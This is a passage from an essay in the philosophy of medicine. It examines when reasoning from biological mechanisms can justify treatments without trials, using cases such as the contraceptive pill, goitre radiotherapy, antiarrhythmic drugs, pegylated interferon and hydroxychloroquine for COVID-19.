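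An average can also hide the reversal. If half the women in a study belong in the top row and half in the bottom, the average result will be 3.5 fewer cases per 10,000. That is correct for the group as a whole, but a woman in the bottom row who relied on it would be taking a drug that raises her risk.

Whether the pill raises a woman's risk of thrombosis also depends on what she would do instead. If she would use another reliable contraceptive, she is unlikely to become pregnant either way, so $p$ is close to zero and the direct effect is nearly all that counts. If she would use no contraception, she may be in the top row. It is easy to establish that the pill causes thrombosis and wrongly assume that this settles whether taking it will make thrombosis more likely for a particular woman.

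Simple addition works here because hardly anyone is both pregnant and on the pill. In other cases, the pathways may affect each other. Howick warns that researchers can't assume mechanisms are independent, and that each mechanism usually changes only the probability of an outcome, as smoking does with lung cancer. If one pathway strengthens or weakens another, the sum needs a term for the interaction, which studies of each pathway alone won't provide. This is why he later requires an inference from mechanisms to account explicitly for chance and interaction.

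### Masking and compensation

In the middle row of the table, the pill causes 5 cases and prevents 5 others. A large, perfectly run trial in these women would find no effect on thrombosis, even though both mechanisms were operating. Philosophers call it masking when one mechanism hides the effect of an opposing one. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, describes masking as part of the problem of incomplete knowledge, because a treatment may trigger unknown mechanisms that cancel its expected benefit.

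Masking makes a disappointing trial harder to interpret. One of Wilde's examples is glue ear, in which sticky fluid builds up behind the eardrum. Surgeons insert a small tube, called a grommet, to equalise the pressure so that the fluid can drain. According to Wilde, experts now think that grommets offer no benefit for the condition. Drainage may do little good, in which case the reasoning about the mechanism was wrong. Or drainage may help while something else about the tube does as much harm, in which case the reasoning was right and the treatment would be useful if surgeons could avoid the harm.

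The difference may not matter to a doctor who only has to decide whether to use the treatment. Wilde notes that an established correlation between a treatment and an outcome is evidence of the net effect, which already includes the effects of any masking mechanisms. But that net effect was measured in the people studied, and as with the pill, it can change when the balance between the pathways changes.

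Sometimes the opposing mechanism is the body's own reaction to the change a drug causes, which is usually called compensation. Many bodily systems keep some quantity roughly constant and counteract a drug that changes it. Howick and colleagues give the example of St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood. In the laboratory, it increases the activity of a family of enzymes that help break down about half of all known drugs and many steroids, so one would expect it to lower the level of androgens, steroid hormones such as testosterone. A clinical study found no such reduction, "presumably because of some compensatory mechanism".

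How this might work is easiest to see from the balance between production and removal. When a hormone's level is steady,

$$\text{level} = \frac{\text{rate of production}}{\text{rate of removal per unit of hormone}}$$

If St John's wort speeds up the removal of testosterone by 30%, the level should fall by about 23% as long as production stays the same. But the brain monitors testosterone and signals for more when there is too little. If production also rises by 30%, the level returns to where it began, and a blood test shows no change.

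That is a reasonable guess, but the study was a pilot in healthy volunteers, and Howick and colleagues infer the compensation from the lack of an effect. There are other explanations. For example, the effect may have been too small to detect. If the enzymes account for only a tenth of the hormone's removal, doubling their activity would speed up removal by 10% and lower the hormone level by about 9%, which a small study could easily miss. Measuring hormone production would help decide between these explanations, because compensation requires production to rise.

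The body makes testosterone but does not make most drugs, so if St John's wort speeds up the removal of a medicine, no gland produces more to make up for it. Doctors warn patients that the herb can weaken other treatments, including the contraceptive pill. The laboratory finding about the enzymes therefore does carry over to real patients for some substances. Howick and colleagues use the case to show that a mechanism may behave differently outside the laboratory, but an equally good reading is that the enzymes behaved as expected and the hormone level also depended on something else.

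Compensation can also overshoot. Opioids relieve pain, but long use can make a patient more sensitive to it. Tamara King and others (2005) asked whether this added pain partly explains why patients need larger and larger doses. If so, a doctor who raises the dose because the pain is getting worse may be strengthening the process that causes it. Because the drug's effect can reverse within one patient over time, sorting patients into those it helps and those it harms would not be enough.

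### Is a paradox only a sign of ignorance?

Someone who trusts mechanistic reasoning can reply that paradoxical responses like these show only that researchers haven't found another mechanism yet. On this view, if a drug helps one patient and harms another, the patients must differ in some way, and a doctor who knew the difference could have predicted both results.

The history of medicine offers much support for this reply. Neurologists resolved much of the puzzle about epilepsy drugs by sorting patients by seizure type. Cox (2004) recounts how an Australian physician, Gregg, noticed in 1941 that several newborns with the same malformation had mothers who had been in early pregnancy at the height of a rubella epidemic. Many later studies established that the malformation occurs only if the mother had not been exposed to rubella before the pregnancy and was then exposed in the first three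 months. If researchers had not identified these two conditions, rubella would have seemed to harm some babies and spare others at random.

The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard expected all of medicine to become as reliable as the treatment of the itch, a skin disease caused by a tiny parasite. Howick and colleagues quote him as writing that because doctors knew the parasite and how to poison it, they cured the disease "*always* without any exception", given the right conditions.

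Howick and colleagues answer that the appeal to a further mechanism "seems to rely on a determinist metaphysics that requires independent arguments". Determinism is the view that the complete state of the world at one time allows only one future. If determinism is false, two patients could be alike in every respect and still respond in opposite ways, and there would be no further mechanism to find. Howick and colleagues suggest that mechanisms might not behave regularly at all.

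Most philosophers would at least accept that causes need not determine their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, the success of quantum mechanics has shaken confidence in determinism and led many philosophers to look for a theory of causation that does not depend on it. Many also find it counterintuitive that a cause could leave its effect undetermined. Glynn observes that the apparent role of chance has done little to persuade anyone that the world is not causal.

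Still, the reply counts only against the claim that there must always be a hidden difference. A researcher who looks for one between these particular patients only needs to think it likely in their case, and the epilepsy and rubella examples are evidence that such searches often succeed. The reply shows that a paradoxical response could come from irreducible chance, but it is not evidence that any specific one does.

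Chance would also undermine mechanistic reasoning less than the reply suggests. Physicists can't predict when a single radioactive atom will decay, but they can predict very accurately how many atoms in a large sample will decay in an hour. Similarly, if a drug gave identical patients a 30% chance of improving and a 10% chance of getting worse, nobody could predict what would happen to a particular patient, but out of a thousand, about 300 would improve and about 100 would get worse. Mechanistic reasoning about groups needs stable probabilities, which can exist whether or not determinism is true.

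Even if the body were deterministic, patients would not be predictable. Howick and colleagues mention that some mechanisms are extremely sensitive to their starting conditions. In the example of the 10 cm loop in the heart, the wave dies out if the signal travels at 41 cm per second but circles at 39. The outcome isn't random, but a doctor who can't measure the speed that precisely can't predict it any better than if it were.

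Treating the same patient repeatedly could provide some evidence about which view is right in a given case. In an n-of-1 trial, one patient receives the drug and a comparison treatment in separate periods, in random order. A patient who gets worse in every drug period probably has some lasting feature that explains the response. If the patient sometimes improves on the drug and sometimes gets worse, chance becomes more plausible but isn't proven, because the patient may have changed between periods in some way that nobody measured. The method suits only fairly stable, long-lasting conditions, and it would be indefensible where the paradoxical response might be fatal.

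Howick's second answer is more persuasive and does not depend on determinism. He grants that the problem may come entirely from ignorance, but doctors have often been wrong about how a treatment affects a mechanism, even one they thought they understood. If every paradoxical response is due to an undiscovered mechanism, then undiscovered mechanisms are common, and doctors have more reason to be cautious when relying on current knowledge. They have to treat patients before those mechanisms are found, so knowing that an explanation exists in principle does not help them.

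The two views lead to different research. If there are differences between patients to find, it is worth paying for the tests and subgroup studies that might reveal them. But an imaginative researcher can invent a mechanism to fit any surprising result. Aronson advises explaining a newly observed drug reaction by mechanisms already demonstrated elsewhere, because one devised for the occasion "may deceive". The explanation of absence seizures meets this standard reasonably well, since physiologists can record the bursts in the thalamus without giving anyone an epilepsy drug. The compensation proposed to explain the St John's wort result meets it less well until someone measures how much hormone the volunteers were producing.

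## What must mechanistic evidence show before it can be relied on?

Howick and colleagues note in their 2010 paper that good trials may be unavailable, unfeasible, unethical or unnecessary, so doctors sometimes have to choose a treatment using other evidence. They want people to judge the quality of mechanistic reasoning, as people already do with trials, and they propose two rules: the chain of inference must be "not incomplete", and it must take potential complexity into account.

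### The two conditions

Howick gives fuller versions of both conditions a year later. Under the completeness condition, researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the intervention to the outcome and established how those mechanisms behave when the intervention acts on them. Under the complexity condition, anyone who infers a benefit for patients must explicitly consider that the mechanisms interact and that they only change probabilities. The second condition adds to the first because a researcher could know both of the contraceptive pill's effects on thrombosis and still not know which is larger.

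Howick uses the double negative "not incomplete" deliberately. He accepts that no evidence is perfect, so he asks how far a piece of reasoning avoids the known flaws, "in the spirit of" the statistician Ronald Fisher and the philosopher Karl Popper. In Fisher's tests, data can count against a hypothesis, but failing to reject it does not prove it. Popper held that a theory's standing depends on surviving serious attempts to refute it. Similarly, a critic can show that an account is incomplete by finding a missing pathway, but nobody can prove that no pathways are missing.

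Surviving a search means little if the search was unlikely to find anything. Let $m$ be the probability that an account omits an important pathway, and $s$ the probability that a search would find such a pathway if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability of an omission becomes

$$\frac{m(1-s)}{m(1-s) + (1-m)}$$

Suppose $m$ is 30%. If a casual search with a 20% chance of success finds nothing, $m$ falls only to about 26%, whereas if a thorough search with a 90% chance finds nothing, it falls to about 4%. The result depends heavily on how thorough the search was, and Howick sets no standard for how thorough it must be.

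He also applies the condition less strictly than he defines it. His definition requires that researchers have identified the mechanisms and established their behaviour, but when he applies it to an example, he is satisfied that there are "no obvious gaps", which is much easier to achieve. The complexity condition is loose too, since a single sentence admitting that a drug may sometimes do harm would arguably "consider" complexity. To be useful, it must require some estimate of the net effect and of how uncertain that estimate is.

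### Shrinking a goitre to help a patient breathe

Howick's example of reasoning that meets both conditions concerns goitre, an enlarged thyroid gland in the neck. A large goitre can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. He says radiotherapy will help. The treatment in the studies he cites is radioactive iodine, which the thyroid absorbs, so most of the radiation damages thyroid tissue. The reasoning has three links: the gland shrinks, the windpipe widens, and the patient breathes better.

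The first link has good support. *Does Radioactive Iodine Treatment Affect Thyroid Size and Tracheal Diameter?* reports that thyroid volume was 36% lower six months after treatment, and that earlier studies had found reductions of 35% to 50% over a year.

For the second link, *Determining the Thyroid Gland Volume Causing Tracheal Compression* used CT scans to compare gland size with windpipe width, and found that patients with larger glands tended to have narrower windpipes. Because this compares different patients, it doesn't show that a windpipe reopens when the gland beside it shrinks. The windpipe usually should reopen, but long compression can weaken it so that it no longer holds itself open, a condition called tracheomalacia. *Tracheomalacia following a total thyroidectomy*, a case report, gives estimates from 0% to 5.3% for how often this happens after surgeons remove the thyroid.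 The risk may be quite different with radioactive iodine, which works slowly and leaves part of the gland in place. Still, tracheomalacia is a known way that relieving the pressure could leave a patient struggling to breathe, and Howick doesn't mention it.

Physics supports the third link. When air flows smoothly through a round tube, resistance is inversely proportional to the square of the tube's cross-sectional area. If the area of the windpipe at its narrowest point increases by 20%, resistance there falls by about 31%. Flow through a narrowed windpipe is often turbulent, so this figure is rough, but a wider airway will still offer less resistance. The CT study also cites earlier research in which patients with a wider windpipe at its narrowest point had better respiratory function.

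The physics is important here because correlations do not reliably add up to a chain. Suppose smaller glands correlate at 0.6 with wider windpipes, and wider windpipes correlate at 0.6 with better breathing. The correlation between smaller glands and better breathing must then lie within

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

which here runs from −0.28 to 1. Two fairly strong correlations therefore leave open whether patients with smaller glands breathe better or worse. The goitre chain is convincing because we know how pressure narrows a tube and how a narrow tube restricts air.

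Howick adds in a footnote that radiotherapy makes the thyroid swell for a short time. The treatment may therefore narrow the airway before widening it, which would be a brief paradoxical response, and he claims a benefit only "at least in the longer term". A few days of swelling would be most dangerous for the patients with the most to gain from a wider airway. Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for doctors, lists concerns about compression among the reasons why radioactive iodine may not suit adults whose nodular goitre produces too much hormone. Howick's example is about goitres in general, but the difficulty is likely to be similar.

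Howick reports that a 2008 trial by Bonnema and others "unsurprisingly" found that radiotherapy improved breathing, and he wonders whether it was ethical to run the trial when the reasoning was already so good. But according to its title, the trial tested radioactive iodine given with thyrotropin, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, so the result is weaker evidence for radioactive iodine alone. The swelling was also a good reason to run a trial, because the known mechanisms gave reason to expect an early harm and a later benefit but didn't show how large either would be.

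### Can the complexity condition be met without trials?

Howick introduces the goitre case as one where mechanistic reasoning might suffice "without comparative clinical studies", but he relies on such studies to show both that the treatment shrinks goitres and that it causes no paradoxical responses or severe side effects. The mechanistic reasoning replaced only a trial that measured breathing. It added one inference, from a result that trials had established (a smaller gland) to an outcome that patients care about.

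That is a real saving, but a smaller one than Howick claims. Howick and colleagues meant the conditions to let mechanistic reasoning help where trials are unavailable or unethical. If meeting the complexity condition takes trials, doctors will be least able to use such reasoning where they most need it. The problem is smaller when the treatment already has another use. If thousands of patients have taken a drug in trials for one disease, those trials provide some evidence about its safety when a doctor considers it for another.

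Safety evidence of this kind is much better at excluding new harms than at excluding paradoxical responses. If a side effect never occurs naturally and none of 300 patients on a drug develops it, the true rate is probably below 1%. (With no cases among $n$ patients, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$.) Detecting a paradoxical response takes a comparison group, because some patients would have got worse without the drug. The danger of antiarrhythmic drugs was hard to detect for this reason, since sudden death was already common among the patients who took them.

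One way to deal with complexity without a trial of the whole treatment is to block the unwanted pathway, so that nobody has to estimate its effect. Aronson gives the example of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Doctors treat it with drugs that increase the effect of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger. Acetylcholine strengthens the muscles by acting on one type of receptor, but it also causes unwanted effects by acting on a second type. A doctor can add another drug that blocks only the second type. The added drug has its own effects, which also need checking.

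In other cases the result is visible at once. Aronson notes that because blood in the veins flows towards the heart, it should be easier to draw blood from small veins with the needle pointing against the flow. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues argue more generally, in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, that people can recognise a treatment's effect most confidently when it is large compared with the normal course of the condition and appears quickly. But then most of the evidence comes from the observed recovery, and the doctor would have good reason to use the treatment even with no idea of the mechanism.

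A mathematical model could also combine the opposing pathways. Fuller, in *Predicting the Results of Medical Interventions*, a talk on why predictions from mechanisms fail, includes an equation from a model of blood sugar:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \frac{G - F_3(X,Y) - F_4(X,Y)}{V}$$

Here $Y$ is the concentration of glucose and $X$ that of insulin. $G$ is the rate at which a doctor injects glucose, $F_3$ the rate at which the liver stores it, $F_4$ the rate at which other tissues use it, and $V$ the volume of fluid it spreads through. The concentration rises if the injection outpaces storage and use, and falls if insulin speeds those two processes up enough. A model like this meets the complexity condition far better than a verbal account could, because researchers can use it to calculate which way the level will move and how fast. But they have to measure $F_3$ and $F_4$ in living bodies, and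 the equation has no term for a pathway that nobody has discovered.

### How would anyone know that nothing is missing?

The most direct check is to compare the effect predicted from the known pathways with the actual effect. The additional deaths among patients taking antiarrhythmic drugs revealed a missing pathway in this way. But this check requires knowing the outcome that the reasoning was supposed to predict. Before a trial, researchers can only check the earlier steps, such as whether the windpipe widens as much as the shrinking of the gland would suggest, and the antiarrhythmic drugs passed every check of that kind.

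Knowing where an intervention can act is a better reason for confidence than not having noticed a gap in the mechanism. Radioactive iodine collects mainly in the thyroid, which affects breathing mostly by pressing on the windpipe, so there are few other routes to consider. Antiarrhythmic drugs act throughout the heart, on both damaged and healthy muscle, and the outcome they were meant to prevent was a failure of the heart's electrical system. Someone comparing the two treatments in advance could have seen that the heart drugs had many more possible ways to affect the outcome. Even for goitre the argument isn't conclusive, because radioactive iodine leaves some patients with a permanent shortage of thyroid hormone, which acts on much of the body.

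### Would the conditions have stopped the antiarrhythmic drugs?

Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018) argue in *An Introduction to Mechanisms* that people paid too little attention to the evidence about these drugs. There was little reason to think that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. They cite Bennett Holman's argument that drug companies were largely responsible for the choice of this surrogate outcome. But they say the problem is visible "at least in retrospect", and a standard that works only in retrospect wouldn't have helped a doctor in 1986.

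Most of the relevant facts were available by then. The link between extra beats and deaths was a correlation, earlier trials had shown no clear benefit, and a 1981 report had described dangerous rhythms in patients on encainide. The reasoning fails the strict reading of the completeness condition, since nobody had established how suppressing the beats would affect survival. It might well have passed the lenient reading, because the account connected the pill to the patient's survival with no obvious gap. The complexity condition should have prompted someone to ask how often the drugs caused arrhythmias in recent heart attack survivors, and no one had a good answer.

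So a strict assessor could have flagged these drugs beforehand. The same assessor would probably have flagged beta-blockers, which did reduce deaths after a heart attack, because it was unclear which of their effects was responsible. Rejecting one bad treatment therefore doesn't show that a standard can tell good reasoning from bad, only that it is strict. To test the standard, assessors would have to rate many mechanistic arguments without knowing the trial results, and the treatments they passed would have to do better than those they failed. Howick offers no such test.

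Parkkinen and colleagues also discuss the more recent failure of dalcetrapib, a drug that raises the ratio of HDL ("good") to LDL ("bad") cholesterol. They think there was arguably some good mechanistic evidence that it would lower the risk of coronary heart disease, but a large trial found no significant effect. Later research identified two genetic groups, one of which seemed to benefit while the other was harmed. Parkkinen and colleagues consider this a credible resolution, which seems too confident because researchers found the difference only after the trial had failed. If the difference is real, nobody looking for gaps in the mechanism before the trial could reasonably have been expected to list it.

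Dalcetrapib could still have failed the completeness condition on the strict reading, because nobody had shown that raising the ratio prevents heart disease. But then the condition depends on trials too, since usually the only way to find out what changing a surrogate does is to change it in some patients and compare them with others. The goitre case avoids this problem because its last link is a matter of physics, air passing through a tube, but few links in medicine are that simple.

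### What kind of mistake was it?

Fuller places the fault in the model of the mechanism. The reasoning may follow from the model, but the model can be incorrect, incomplete, or at the wrong level of abstraction. He shows that the antiarrhythmic case fits either of the first two descriptions. A model in which a steadier rhythm leads to survival is incorrect if there is no such effect, or incomplete if the effect depends on other factors that the model leaves out. If the model is incorrect, researchers should abandon the treatment, but if it is incomplete, they should look for patients who meet the missing conditions.

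A mechanistic claim can be too abstract or too specific. "GABA inhibits nerve cells" is too abstract to predict which seizures an epilepsy drug will make worse. Fuller borrows an example of the opposite mistake from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. "Educating mothers improves children's nutrition" is too specific if the benefit comes from educating whoever buys and provides the food, and the prediction will fail in places where that is someone else. Completeness therefore can't just mean adding detail, because the more detailed claim is misleading in this case.

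Fuller also recognises that a flawed model may predict well enough. He asks whether it is wrong or incomplete "in ways that matter for the mechanistic prediction". Howick's condition is similarly limited to the relevant mechanisms, those that link the intervention with the outcome. Fuller's wording makes it clearer that a gap matters only if filling it would change the prediction. Every account of the body has gaps, and most have no bearing on a given treatment. But judging whether a gap matters requires some idea of what would fill it.

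He also raises the possibility that masking and complexity are only problems of incomplete models, in which case Howick's two conditions would reduce to one. This has some merit, since a model that included the strength of every pathway and every interaction would leave nothing for the complexity condition to add. In practice, though, the conditions are worth keeping separate, because researchers often know which pathways exist long before they can measure them. An assessor should be able to tell them whether they still need to find pathways or to measure the ones they know.

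### Evidence for a mechanism and evidence from one

Aronson distinguishes "evidence based mechanism" from "mechanism based evidence", which people easily confuse. The first is evidence that a mechanism exists and that it produces a certain outcome. The second is what people get when they use the mechanism to support a further conclusion. Pharmacologists had excellent evidence that flecainide blocks sodium channels and suppresses extra heartbeats. None of this was evidence that the drug saves lives, and better laboratory studies of the channels would not have changed that.

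An article from Howick's centre in Oxford, CEBM, goes further and argues that reasoning from mechanisms isn't evidence. If a laboratory finds that a drug inhibits an enzyme that breaks down other medicines, this suggests that the drug will interact with them in patients. The article calls this a hypothesis and counts only studies in living patients as evidence for or against it. It accepts that a strong mechanism makes the hypothesis more probable to begin with.

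Much of this dispute is over whether to call the mechanism's contribution "evidence" or a "prior probability", and the calculation is the same either way. Suppose a favourable trial result is ten times as likely if a drug works as if it doesn't. If the drug had a 10% chance of working beforehand, the result raises that chance to about 53%. If knowledge of the mechanism had already put the chance at 50%, the same result raises it to about 91%.

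Formal grading schemes continue to handle mechanistic evidence cautiously. CEBM's own levels of evidence rank mechanism-based reasoning last for four of six types of question, and according to *An abductive inferential system approach to weight of evidence syntheses*, GRADE still treats mechanistic research as a surrogate for the outcome of interest.

The substantive disagreement is whether a doctor may act on a mechanism before anyone has tested the prediction. Aronson calls it "a capital mistake" to justify a treatment this way without first showing that the predicted outcome occurs. That is hard to reconcile with the 2010 paper, which he co-wrote and which said that good mechanistic reasoning should count as evidence that a treatment works. Taken literally, his later rule seems too strict, because it would have stopped doctors before 2008 from recommending radioactive iodine to help a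 patient breathe, even one who was too frail for surgery. Such a patient had few alternatives, trials had already shown that the gland would shrink, and a doctor who knew about the early swelling could watch for it. A doctor who gave flecainide to a heart attack survivor with no symptoms had much less excuse, because the patient could safely have gone without the drug and nobody could have detected the harm in time to prevent it.

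## Can trials and mechanisms make up for each other's weaknesses?

Little mechanistic reasoning meets Howick's conditions for justifying a treatment on its own. Some philosophers propose a less demanding role for mechanisms, in which they and trials or other comparative studies support each other. This view, called evidential pluralism, grew out of Russo and Williamson's (2007) argument in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that causal claims in medicine need evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism.

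### What the thesis requires

Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, restates the thesis more carefully. To establish a causal claim, researchers normally need to show that the supposed cause and effect are correlated after allowing for confounders, which are other factors connected with both. They also need to show that some mechanism links the two and can account for the correlation, but they don't need to know its details. Establishing a claim is a high standard, because it means being confident that the claim is true and that further evidence won't overturn it. Doctors may reasonably act on less evidence when a treatment is cheap or when waiting is dangerous.

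Researchers ask for a mechanism because correlations have many sources. Williamson lists thirteen possible explanations of an observed correlation, and only one is that the first thing causes the second. For example, investigators may treat one group of patients more attentively, or measure so many outcomes that one of them differs by chance. He uses mobile phones and cancer as an example of a correlation that wasn't enough to establish causation. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) found that the largest study linked the heaviest phone use to certain cancers, as did a large Swedish study. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the agency considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, without ruling out that phones cause cancer.

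Russo and Williamson also argue from history. Ignaz Semmelweis had comparative evidence that antiseptic procedures would reduce deadly fevers after childbirth, but his colleagues rejected it, arguably because there was no germ theory to explain it. Doctors did not fully accept Doll and Hill's studies linking smoking to lung cancer until researchers had established a mechanism. When Warren and Marshall claimed that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach ulcers, they met with ridicule until there was a mechanism.

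Howick draws the opposite lesson from these cases. Semmelweis was right, and many mothers and babies died because doctors waited for an explanation. The history shows that doctors have demanded mechanisms, but not that they should. Howick also cites treatments that doctors accepted without demanding a mechanism. Besides aspirin, these include general anaesthesia, whose mechanism is still poorly understood, and deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain suppress the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Nobody knows with any certainty how the stimulation works.

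Williamson replied in a letter that he and Howick were "talking at cross-purposes". Howick was discussing inferences from a mechanism to a treatment's effect, whereas Williamson meant evidence that a linking mechanism exists, which a randomised trial can provide. On this reading, aspirin is not a counterexample, because doctors had good reason to believe that it worked through some mechanism. Howick objects that a trial is evidence of a mechanism only if we assume that every real effect has a mechanism. In that case, the trial has already established the effect, and the mechanism adds nothing.

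Howick seems right about large, well-run trials, where the two positions lead to the same decisions. The thesis matters more when comparative studies are weak enough that bias could explain their results. In *Mechanistic evidence*, Illari (2011) finds the thesis ambiguous in several ways and supports two weaker versions of it but not the stronger ones.

Howick considers one case that seems to favour the thesis. In 2000 Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 people who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayer, and the differences were statistically significant. Howick thinks readers can reject the result without appealing to mechanisms, because the differences were tiny and might have been picked from many outcomes. But plenty of drug trials have the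 same flaws and still persuade people. Readers look harder for flaws in this one because they are sure that prayer can't shorten a fever that ended years earlier.

### The reinforced concrete argument

Howick says he might accept a weaker claim, that a false result is less likely when both kinds of evidence support it. In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2014) defend a similar claim by comparing the two kinds of evidence to the materials in reinforced concrete. Concrete resists compression and steel resists tension, so together they bear loads that neither could bear alone. A mechanism shows how a treatment could work but not whether some unknown pathway cancels the benefit. A trial would detect this because it measures the net effect, but it may be biased. A known mechanism makes it more credible that the trial's result reflects a real effect.

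Hormone replacement therapy is an awkward case for this argument, because a mechanism and comparative studies agreed on a false conclusion. A pluralist can answer that the studies hadn't accounted for the differences between women who took hormones and women who didn't, so nobody had established the correlation in the required sense. That is fair, but it means that adding a mechanism can't make up for a serious uncorrected bias in a study. Here the mechanism made the problem worse because it made the biased result look more believable.

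### Hepatitis C: what each kind of evidence added

In *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*, Daniel Auker-Howlett and Michael Wilde apply the argument to hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver. Doctors used to treat the chronic form with interferon, a protein the body makes against viruses, and the antiviral drug ribavirin. Interferon leaves the body quickly. Even with three doses a week, patients had too little in their bodies to be useful for about two days of each week, while the virus multiplied fast. Manufacturers therefore attached a polymer, polyethylene glycol, to the interferon. This "pegylated" version is a larger molecule, so the kidneys and cells clear it more slowly and enzymes break it down less easily. Useful amounts stayed in the blood for up to a week.

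The mechanism alone did not show that the new version was better. Attaching the polymer can also make it harder for interferon to bind to its receptors, and a review from the time called the net activity of such products "difficult, if not impossible to predict". The trials alone weren't conclusive either. A systematic review of 27 randomised trials found that more patients on the pegylated version had no detectable virus in their blood six months later, but judged every trial to be at high risk of bias. The only blinded trial found no advantage. (Judging by its title, that trial compared pegylated interferon with a different product, consensus interferon, so it may say little about the standard one.)

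Auker-Howlett and Wilde conclude that the two kinds of evidence together justified the switch. Evidence about the mechanism can strengthen the evidence from trials even if the mechanism gives no reason to expect a benefit, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose positive trials appear 90% of the time when a new version is better, 40% of the time when it makes no difference (because of bias), and 5% of the time when it is worse.

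| What is known about the change to the drug | Better | No difference | Worse | Chance that it is better, after positive trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to suggest it matters | 5% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| It has strong effects in both directions | 40% | 20% | 40% | 78% |

In the second row, a doctor who knew only the mechanism would have no reason to prefer either version. But the mechanism makes "no difference" unlikely, and that is the case in which biased trials are most likely to mislead. Out of 1,000 such drugs, 400 would be better and 360 of those would have positive trials, compared with 80 of the 200 that make no difference and 20 of the 400 that are worse. So the mechanism shows that the change probably matters, and the trials show in which direction. They can reinforce each other in this way without a complete account of the mechanism.

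Knowing that the drug stays in the blood for a week does not make the unblinded trials any less biased, though. If the bias were strong enough to produce positive results even for a worse drug, the 78% figure would fall sharply.

The case is also better as an example of good reasoning than as an account of what happened. The review of 27 trials came out in 2014, but a 2006 article that Auker-Howlett and Wilde cite had already explained the switch. The people who made the switch therefore can't have been weighing the review's findings. The outcome was also a surrogate, the absence of detectable virus, so the combined evidence doesn't directly show whether patients lived longer.

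### Drugs repurposed for COVID-19

Mechanisms can also count against a positive trial. Maziarz and Stencel (2022), in *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19*, start from the number of trials. On 23 December 2020 a registry listed 2,302 randomised trials of treatments for the disease, 168 of them testing hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, one trial in twenty of a useless drug gives a positive result by chance. If none of the drugs worked, 2,000 trials would produce about 100 such results. (Half would normally make the drug look harmful, so the number of misleading successes would be nearer 50.)

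The probability that a positive result is false is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi) + \pi(1-\beta)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that a useless drug looks useful, $\pi$ the share of tested drugs that work, and $1-\beta$ the chance that a trial detects a drug that works. Maziarz and Stencel cite a study of 834 drug candidates, of which fewer than 2% reached the market in a different area of medicine from the one they were meant for. Taking 2% as a rough guide to $\pi$, with $\alpha$ at 2.5% and an 80% chance of detection, about 60% of positive results would be false. If researchers tested only drugs with a good mechanistic case, and this raised $\pi$ to 20%, the figure would drop to 11%.

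The case for using hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 rested on experiments in kidney cells from African green monkeys, where the drug stopped the virus from entering. Researchers later found that the virus depends on an enzyme called cathepsin L to infect these cells. Cathepsin L works only in acidic conditions, and the drug makes the relevant compartments of the cell less acidic. In human lung cells the virus uses a different enzyme, TMPRSS2, which doesn't need acidity, so the drug doesn't block infection. Large trials found no benefit, and neither did a 491-person trial that tested the drug soon after the first symptoms.

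Maziarz and Stencel argue that evidence against a mechanism deserves more trust than evidence for one. A drug that works in the laboratory may still fail in the body for many reasons, while one broken link in a mechanism is enough to stop the drug working by that mechanism. This asymmetry is useful, but it doesn't rule out benefits through other mechanisms. Dexamethasone, a steroid, reduces deaths in severe COVID-19 by calming the immune response rather than by stopping the virus. If hydroxychloroquine had helped patients in a similar way, the experiments on lung cells would not have revealed it. Ruling out every benefit requires either a trial or a fairly complete account of what the drug does.

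Two of their other claims seem too strong. They think regulators who weighed mechanisms properly would have been less likely to authorise the drug, but they also say that nobody knew about the two enzymes when the United States authorised it. Regulators could only have noticed that the evidence came from the wrong kind of cell, which was a good reason for caution but didn't show that the drug wouldn't work. Chance is also a poor explanation for some of the positive results. In an observational study of 2,541 patients, those on hydroxychloroquine had a 66% lower hazard of death, with a p-value below 0.001. Chance would rarely produce a result like that, so differences between the patients who got the drug and those who didn't are a more likely cause.

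### Does a wider range of evidence mean more bias?

Critics worry that pluralism gives people with something to sell more evidence to choose from. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) reports Howick's argument that it "plays into the hands of industry", since drug companies would have welcomed approval of antiarrhythmic drugs based on a mechanism and a surrogate outcome. Other critics point to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that US regulators approved largely on mechanistic evidence and that its maker later abandoned. Another objection is that a rule such as "approve after two positive trials" is harder to manipulate than a panel's overall judgement of many kinds of study.

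Jones and colleagues reply that studies with different designs tend to have different biases, so agreement between them is harder to attribute to bias. If an association study and a laboratory study each misled 20% of the time, independently of each other, both would mislead only 4% of the time. But if one company pays for both and publishes only what suits it, their errors are not independent, and the figure could be close to 20%. Jones and colleagues suggest that industry funds mechanistic studies less often, which would reduce this risk if it held for the drug in question.

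They also recommend procedures like IARC's. The agency searches the literature and invites the public to submit studies. Separate groups of experts assess the human, animal and mechanistic evidence, and a fixed table turns their ratings into a classification. This leaves a panel much less room to reach the conclusion it wanted. Limited evidence in humans can still lead to the top category, "carcinogenic to humans", if the animal evidence is sufficient and the mechanistic evidence is strong. But sufficient human evidence puts a substance in that category whatever the mechanistic rating, which is closer to Howick's position than to a requirement for two separate kinds of evidence.

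Much of this dispute is about whether mechanistic evidence is an additional requirement or a substitute. Jones and colleagues treat it as an additional requirement, so fewer claims count as established and companies have more to prove. Maziarz and Stencel also want to let a good mechanism support weak trials so that regulators can authorise a drug sooner, the use Howick fears.

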